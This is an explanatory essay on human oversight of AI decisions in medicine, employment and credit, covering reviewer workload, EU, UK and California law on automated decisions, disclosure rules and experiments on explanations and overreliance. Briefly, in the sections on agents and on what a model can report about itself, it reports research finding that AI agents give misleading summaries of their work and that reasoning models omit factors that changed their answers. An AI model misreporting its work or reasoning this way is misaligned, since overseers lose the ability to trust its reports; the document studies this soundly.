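If reviewers often fail to improve on the system, a regulator could stop relying on them. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) makes this case for medicine. Price, a law professor, argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of making AI safe to treating clinicians, and that research shows these clinicians are poorly prepared for it. Michigan Law's introduction to an interview with him describes them as often unavailable, ineffective or both.

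The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the argument that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate an AI recommendation, and that automation bias will persist even after medical schools teach more about AI. One of Price's examples is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to discover this.

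For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking roles, with training and support. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether an AI system is safe with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work after it reaches the market. A system that passed could work in places with few specialists, where requiring a specialist's review might leave patients with neither a specialist nor the AI.

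Price later wrote in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that mistakes by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that even an obvious injury may not be reported to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator. This makes the proposal harder to carry out, because auditors cannot wait for complaints. They have to pick cases at random and work out the right answers afresh, which takes the time of the same kind of expert the proposal is meant to spare. Audits need far fewer of these experts, but small hospitals may have none available.

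Random samples can also miss harm to small groups. If 2% of the hospital's letters concern patients who need an interpreter, eight of these letters arrive each day and a random sample of 48 contains about one. The system could fail these patients badly while its overall error rate looked low. An auditor can largely solve this by sampling more heavily from small groups, but someone has to identify the groups first. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, also says that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly, but it puts more of the blame on institutions and on inequalities that AI can amplify.

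Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that having a doctor review an AI tool's advice shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless while the tool marks it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to needless and harmful treatment. Overriding it means extra paperwork, and legal liability if the tool was right. Taking the doctor out of the loop could shift that responsibility back, but only if a named person at the developer or the hospital then answers for the system's mistakes.

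The strongest objection to Price's proposal is that some clinicians improve on the AI, as the radiologists in the blood-clot study did. The proposal looks stronger for other tasks. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools studies in which AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%. Rates of false alarms were similar, though only three studies covered readers with AI. The proposal therefore seems best suited to tasks where tests have shown that the clinician adds little, or to places where no clinician is available.

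### When the system takes many steps

So far, the nurse has had one answer to check in each case. An AI agent takes a series of steps towards a goal, using other software to carry them out. Suppose the hospital replaces its sorting system with an agent that reads the record, requests missing test results, chooses a clinic, books the appointment and writes to the patient. If each letter takes 15 steps, the nurse has 6,000 steps to watch in a day and 4.8 seconds for each. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 56 of the 400 letters will still involve at least one mistake.

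Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. The user has to judge whether each action is safe while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, tool requests and reasoning faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission until she approves requests without paying much attention. Its summary of its work may also be misleading, so she can't rely on it to know what the agent did. Over time she loses practice at the task itself, an irony Bainbridge described in process plants.

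They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later oversight even harder. They present this loop as a risk in a position paper and do not demonstrate it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers limited what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched it run, and most never looked closely at its reasoning. Much of their effort went into planning, where they broke work into small pieces that they could test separately.

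They found the results hard to review because they had not written the code. Each time they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Repeated checks quickly use up a reviewer's time. If a quarter of the nurse's ten-minute checks led to a correction and a second full check, she would get through 38 letters a day instead of 48.

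The developers dealt with the volume by taking shortcuts. They skimmed for anything odd, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, and one of them released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month before. Some were much stricter with important code, and one read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so we can't tell from the study how common these habits are. Most participants gave their agents small tasks, and longer ones would probably be harder to review.

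Some of these shortcuts can be made safer. Like Kasneci and Kasneci, Mitchell and colleagues would let an agent take some actions without approval but require approval for consequential ones, so that reviewers can concentrate on decisions that need judgement. Software can check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the clinic is open on the day of an appointment. The agent can present a complete piece of work for review, so that the nurse sees the whole booking instead of 15 separate requests. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output.

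People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes partly from self-reports and early studies, and it is weaker than the argument that there are too many steps for a person to review. Better explanations and activity logs might also help, but a nurse with 4.8 seconds per step has no time to read them.

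When several agents work together, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible, and point to guardrails set before the system goes into use. The hospital could let its agents propose cancelling an appointment without giving them access to the function that cancels it. That limit would still hold when the nurse is too tired at the end of her shift to read what she is approving.

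## Meeting the legal tests of real human involvement

Several laws impose extra duties when no person took a real part in a decision, and a signature isn't enough to show real involvement under any of them. If a nurse approves 400 referral letters a day, her name on each one doesn't settle whether it counts as a human decision. An organisation that wrongly treats such decisions as human may owe people notices and hearings that it never provided.

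### Article 22 and the word "solely"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea of requiring human involvement in decisions to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone. The best-known modern version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. For example, refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

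An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve".

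The largest recent penalty was the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, describes a complete absence of human intervention. Uber plans to appeal. It told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone looked at a driver's case before the account closed. The decision gives less help with harder cases, where someone looked for only a few seconds.

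### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with one such harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

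On that view, nobody could have given OQ a full explanation. The German court hearing her case pointed out that SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

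The judgment shifts the focus from the person who signs a decision to the advice that person relies on, but it sets no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful loan officer will usually agree with an accurate score, and so will a colleague who never opens the file. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what each read and whether either ever decided against the score.

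### The UK's five criteria

The UK replaced Article 22 of its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

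The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published its draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should review the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

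The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager is meaningfully involved because they look at clocking-in records before deciding to warn an employee about lateness. In another, human involvement isn't meaningful because a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects.

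The list is not exhaustive, but it leaves out time and workload, the conditions that kept Poland's employment advisers from exercising real oversight. A reviewer with full authority and good training might seem to meet the test even with only 72 seconds per file, but she would have trouble taking account of the relevant data in that time.

The ICO expects a reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the hospital group were in the UK and the nurse properly checked only 48 of the day's 400 letters, the other 352 would probably count as automated decisions wherever the sorting significantly affected a patient's access to care. Because the letters contain health data, the group would need each patient's explicit consent for those decisions, or a legal or contractual basis combined with a recognised public interest. Sampling can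 still be the best use of the nurse's time, but the group cannot count it as human involvement in the letters she doesn't open.

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer. But on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027.

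### What employers call decision support

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organisations that use AI. Of these, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% said they do so to a significant extent, and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covers AI in general, and the answers are self-reported.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many described the tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement in the decisions. The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings may not represent employers generally.

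These findings also cast doubt on the impact assessment's figure that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep a person involved. But if firms in other fields mislabel their tools as recruiters do, the true figure is higher than the survey suggests.

According to Chambers, a legal publisher, an employer in this position can either accept that the tool is deciding and provide the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person really decides. The first may be the more honest choice for an employer with thousands of applications and two recruiters.

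### California

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025. Rijo reports that the state approved them on 23 September 2025 and that the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

The rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses covered by the rules must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

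An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that part. A Californian loan officer who relies heavily on a score can therefore keep the decision outside the rules if she analyses the score properly and considers the rest of the file. Under SCHUFA, the same heavy reliance could make the score itself an automated decision.

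### Why a person doesn't remove duties under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, having a person make the decision does not exempt an AI system from the strictest duties. Those duties apply to high-risk systems, and the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. The listed purposes include recruiting staff and assessing creditworthiness. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification. Under the draft, as summarised by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use. A developer also can't avoid the classification by dividing the work among several AI systems, because the draft treats them as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

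Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, watch for automation bias in themselves and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

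Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 13 requires developers to give deployers information about the system. The duties in Articles 14 and 26(2) depend on each other, because a clerk needs both a way to override the system and her manager's permission to use it.

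McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how to meet the oversight requirement, how to enforce it or who the person should be. Her opinion piece overstates the problem, since Article 14 is fairly specific about what an overseer must be able to do. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could appoint qualified people, give them the right controls and still not know whether they improve anything.

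Organisations have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an amending law delayed the rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These draft guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties, which may give more detail on what competent oversight involves.

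### A recruiter, a lender and a clinic

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications, invites eight people to interview and clears the list. The other 480 applicants receive a rejection although nobody has considered them.

Those 480 rejections are probably automated decisions under all three privacy regimes. In the EU, the employer would need one of the exceptions to Article 22. In the UK, it could proceed if it had safeguards in place, and in California it would have to give notices and perhaps offer an opt-out. Spending five minutes reading each of the 500 applications would take a person nearly 42 hours. A quicker partial solution is to reject people by a simple rule that a person has set, such as requiring a driving licence for a driving job. Under the ICO's draft, applying such a rule doesn't count as a decision by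 the system.

The ranking tool will be high-risk under the AI Act even if the recruiter reads every application. She can't avoid this by pasting the applications into a general chatbot. Under the Commission's draft, a system also counts as high-risk if its developer promotes it for almost any purpose without consistently excluding high-risk uses. If the developer has properly excluded recruitment, an employer that still uses the chatbot for it may take on the developer's duties.

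A loan officer might see a credit agency's score beside each application and, over a year, refuse 97 of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. In the EU, that pattern suggests that the bank draws strongly on the score, which would make the agency's scoring subject to Article 22 of the GDPR even though she signs each refusal. British courts need not follow the 2023 EU judgment that set this test, so in the UK the question would be how well she reviewed each case.

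The bank can strengthen its case that she is really involved by giving her applicants' payslips and bank statements as well as the score, letting her approve a loan without a manager's permission, and recording her reasons. If she still refuses 97 people, she may simply agree with the score. But if the bank's policy requires refusal below a certain score, her involvement is a formality in those cases because nothing she reads in the payslips can change the decision.

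Closing the clinic mostly falls outside these rules. The closure would affect thousands of patients, but it isn't a decision about any one of them based on their personal data, and the AI Act's list does not include writing a brief about a building and its lease. The chief executive could approve the closure without opening any of the sources and break none of these rules, although health or employment law might require her to consult patients and staff.

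The rules would apply again to the decisions that follow the closure. If software then ranked the clinic's staff for redundancy, or chose which patients to move first based on their records, each person affected could have a claim to real human involvement. For the closure itself, any duty to check the brief has to come from the board or the group's own procedures.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

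In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that a human-involvement test could do harm even if organisations pass it. He surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

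Requiring human oversight can lead an agency to adopt a flawed system because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When mistakes get through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". It adds that when a law exempts decisions involving a person, companies have a reason to say their systems have a human in the loop without explaining what the human does.

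Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify to the public, under Green's proposal, why it should use one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public approved this justification through a democratic process. The ICO's criteria, by contrast, require an organisation to show that a trained person with authority considered each case, but not that their involvement reduces mistakes.

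The EDPS paper of September 2025 agrees with much of the diagnosis. It warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies releasing a defective system. One of its examples, Australia's Robodebt scheme, closely fits Green's argument. From 2016 to 2019 the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but managers' targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

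The EDPS concludes instead that human oversight should remain one safeguard among several, and that reviewers should have enough time, training, authority and usable software. This advice is sensible, but the paper contains no legal interpretation. An agency could also follow all of the advice without ever measuring whether its reviewers catch errors.

Changes in EU law have also removed some of the incentive that worries Wilson and colleagues. Since SCHUFA, a credit score can fall under Article 22 even when a lender signs off on the decision, and under the AI Act an organisation gains no exemption by adding a reviewer. The incentive remains in the UK and California, where an organisation can avoid the duties on automated decisions by showing meaningful human involvement.

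The evidence on oversight is also more mixed than Green's argument implies, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to improve on the AI's results when they were better than the AI at the task. An agency with good evidence would still pass under Green's proposal. The proposal is harder to defend if it requires proof only for the new system, because officials deciding alone also make mistakes, and those would continue during a long approval process. Comparing the proposed arrangement with the agency's current practice would be fairer. Public approval also suits a welfare agency better than a private lender.

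M-25-21, the US memorandum on federal AI, meets part of Green's proposal but doesn't require public approval. The hospital group could get the evidence Green wants by testing the nurse's review on old letters. If her review added nothing, the group would need another reason to keep her approval step.

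## Disclosing what the advice rests on

The laws on automated decisions don't oblige anyone to tell the chief executive what her brief is based on. She has to ask, and she needs more than a list of sources. A brief can cite real documents and still omit the one report that contradicts its conclusion, or come from a system that nobody has tested on this kind of work. At least six things could change how much she relies on it.

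| What to disclose | In the clinic brief | Where a reliable answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Whether anyone has tested the system on decisions like this one | The developer's documents, or the group's own test |
| Documents retrieved | The reports and web pages behind the 40 claims | The software's log of its searches |
| Facts about this case | Patient numbers, the lease, the wording of the request | A saved copy of everything the system received |
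| Omissions | Shorter opening hours, reports found but not cited | A person who compares the log with the brief and knows the clinic |
| Uncertainty | How much missed appointments might rise | The sources themselves, and the system's past results |
| Money | Who profits from the system, who paid for the cited studies | Contracts and the studies' funding statements |

Training, validation and the seller's interests stay much the same from one brief to the next, so the head of planning can look into them when choosing the system and again after each major update. The documents, facts, omissions and uncertainty change with each brief, so the chief executive needs to be told about them each time.

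Disclosures about AI advice can easily leave out how its supplier is paid. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health technology, describes WISeR, a pilot in which AI companies help Medicare decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies' pay depends partly on the savings from refusals. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The software may have left doubtful requests to a person, so the gap doesn't show that the payments biased it. But a clinician who knows about the payments has a reason to check a suggested refusal more carefully.

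### What a language model can report about itself

A system that writes briefs usually combines a language model with software that searches a collection of documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The software can keep an exact log of its search terms, the documents it found and the passages it passed on. The model can also list its documents, and will usually get them right while their text is in its input, but the log is safer because it does not depend on what the model writes. Even when a report's title appears in the log, the model may have received only two paragraphs of its ninety pages.

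A model can't give a dependable account of its training, because it has no catalogue of the texts it learned from. If the analyst asks whether its training covered hospital closures, it will produce a plausible answer that she cannot check. The developer knows more about the training data but may publish little about it.

A reader also can't depend on a model's account of why it reached a conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but someone reading a single brief still can't tell whether its stated reasons are complete. If the analyst's request mentioned the board's savings target, that target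 might have tilted the brief towards closure without appearing among the stated reasons, so she should attach the request.

Omissions are even harder to detect. A reader can compare the log with the brief to see which documents the system found but didn't cite. If the search missed a report, neither this comparison nor the model can identify it, though the clinic's manager might know of it.

A model can repeat a range from a source, such as the 2% to 15% rise in missed appointments. A confidence figure that the model generates itself, such as "90% confident", means little unless someone has checked such figures against results on similar questions. Those results probably won't exist for a clinic closure.

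### The US label for hospital software

From January 2025, a US federal rule required a label for predictive tools in hospital record systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. If a system included a sepsis alert, for example, the developer had to make 31 "source attributes" for the alert available to users.

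HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the attributes, including the tool's developer, funding source, intended and out-of-scope uses, and use of demographic data, along with descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. In a letter defending the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

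ONC has now abolished the requirement in its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, the rule removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. One reason, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, is that developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

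A doctor on a night shift probably doesn't read about training data, though the reports saying so came from the companies that had to produce the labels. Doctors may never have been the main readers. Nonalgorithmic argues that the label mattered most to the hospital teams who buy software and monitor its safety, but it gives no figures for how often they used it. The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

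Developers may keep publishing the information, but hospitals can no longer count on it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the capabilities the rule no longer requires will depend on contracts. A hospital can copy the 31 attributes into its purchase agreement and ask for a new set with every update, as Nonalgorithmic suggests. A large hospital chain will probably find this easier than a small rural hospital with one possible supplier. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it is unclear whether that would restore any disclosure requirements.

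### The FDA's test of independent review

According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. Three concern the data the software analyses and the kind of advice it gives. The fourth, in the wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that a health professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so need not rely primarily on them.

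The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing the software's intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes that the software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. A warning that a kidney test is missing may help a doctor more than a long description of the training data.

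Developers therefore have a reason to disclose, because disclosure can help them avoid device regulation. This partly makes up for the loss of the ONC label. ONC's argument that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA is weaker, because software that meets all four criteria falls outside the FDA's device review.

The test is whether the software is meant to make independent review possible, so a tool could pass even if hardly any doctor opens the explanation. The time available for a decision is a partial exception. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA considers that software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, but it has not defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert might fail for this reason. The hospital group's referral letters might not count as time-critical,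 because the nurse has only 72 seconds per letter due to her workload, not the patients' condition, but she would have just as little chance to review the basis of the advice.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on tools that give a single recommendation. Tools previously had to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation, but Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will no longer enforce this if the single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list, but it gives the doctor no alternatives to compare it with, so the doctor has to rely more on the stated basis to judge it.

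### Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and help the deployer interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must state how well the system works for particular groups and include relevant information about the training and test data.

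Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals will have to use high-risk systems according to these instructions. They cite a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, though the postponement of the high-risk rules has since given hospitals longer to prepare. They also want hospitals to validate a system on site. A developer may report a system's accuracy honestly, but the figure may still not apply to another hospital's patients, as happened with the pneumonia algorithm in Price's example.

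Article 13 deals with the system as a whole. Under it, a hospital would learn that a tool had been tested on adults, but not which passages the tool retrieved for this morning's advice about Mrs Jones. It also doesn't require disclosure of who funded the tool, as the American label did. The information goes to the organisation, so a nurse will see it only if her employer passes it on.

### Sourcing rules for intelligence analysts

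The US intelligence community has rules for written briefs that come closer to what the chief executive needs. Before the invasion of Iraq, intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim depended largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later turned out to have invented his story. Readers of the finished assessment could not easily see how heavily the claim relied on him.

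The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in a finished product and to describe anything that affects a source's quality and credibility, such as its access to the facts or a possible bias. It also provides for a *source summary statement*, which briefly describes the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and identifies those that matter most to the conclusions. A statement for the clinic might read, "The forecast for missed appointments depends on three reports, all about clinics in large cities."

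ICD 203, also from 2015, sets standards for the analysis itself. Analysts must separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain why they are uncertain. The directive gives probability words fixed meanings, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 20% to 45% for "unlikely". Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst can think that a rise in missed appointments is likely but have low confidence in that judgement because there is little evidence.

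These rules assume that the author has read the sources and can answer questions about them. If a language model writes the source summary, somebody has to check that text too, so the planning analyst should write it herself. The directives also contain no experimental evidence that policymakers who read such statements make better decisions.

### When explanations help

Experiments on AI advice suggest that disclosure can make decisions worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer reasoning questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, and its advice helped them. But adding explanations, such as highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answer, didn't help them more than showing just the answer and the AI's confidence. The explanations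 made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The paper's account is that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit.

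Advice about a maze is unusually easy to check, since anyone can trace the suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. Some of the clinic brief is similarly easy to check. If it cites the page of the lease that contains the end date, the chief executive can check the date in a minute. But testing a paragraph that explains why closure is the best option would mean redoing much of the analysis. On this evidence, such a paragraph may do little except make the recommendation more convincing.

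In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

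Sources can also lead people to trust an answer more than they should. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that links and citations made people trust AI answers more even when the links were wrong or invented. This may be compatible with the result of Kim and colleagues, who measured whether people went along with wrong answers rather than how much they said they trusted them. People probably benefit from sources when they open them, and otherwise feel reassured without having checked anything.

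Admitting doubt may help more than giving reasons. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues showed 404 people AI answers to medical questions. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and were right more often. A brief that hedges every sentence would probably lose this effect, because readers could no longer tell which claims were doubtful.

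Reviewers have asked for information more specific than explanations, such as what the AI is good and bad at. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. Among other things, they wanted to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses so that they could choose where to look. The workshops did not test whether this information helps reviewers catch more mistakes, but providing it would take little effort.

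All these experiments used short tasks, and few of the participants had much at stake. An executive who has a week to decide and must answer to a board has better reasons to check the advice, but she also has forty claims to check instead of one.

### Trade secrets

A developer may refuse to disclose how a system works because its method is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with its credit score. The CJEU considered this objection in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to give a full one, partly on grounds of trade secrecy.

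The Court ruled that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy case by case. National law may not require that the secret always take priority.

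The ruling protects individuals whose data a company has used, so it gives the chief executive no right to information about the system behind her brief. But she can still use both of the Court's solutions. The hospital group could have an independent expert examine a developer's test results under a confidentiality agreement. And the analyst could find out what would change the recommendation by rerunning the system with, for example, 20% more patients or a cheaper lease. The analyst should run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Rerunning the system is better than asking the model what would have changed its recommendation, since its answer might not match what it would do.

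Secrecy is also a smaller obstacle than it appears. A court can order the disclosure of documents on how a tool works without demanding the source code, as in the nH Predict case. For the clinic brief, the group already owns much of the useful information, including the request, the patient numbers and the lease. It can make access to search logs a condition of buying the system.

### Too much to read

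ONC's experience suggests that people may ignore a label with 31 entries, as the town councillors ignored their references. People are more likely to read a one-page disclosure, but whoever shortens it can hide what matters, as the chief of staff could with his summary.

The page should therefore contain only what could change the decision, with the full log and request attached. The year the clinic opened can stay in the attachment. An assumption behind the savings figure can't, even if it makes the page less tidy. The planning analyst fills in the page from the log and the saved request, without asking the model to describe its own work. In the clinic's case, it might look like this:

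| Clinic closure brief | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Decision and owner | Whether to close the clinic; the chief executive |
| System | A general-purpose language model with document search. We found no published tests on closure decisions and have run none ourselves. |
| Request | "Should we close this clinic?", with the board's savings target. Full text attached. |
| Documents | The search found 31. The model received passages from 14 and cites 9. List attached. |
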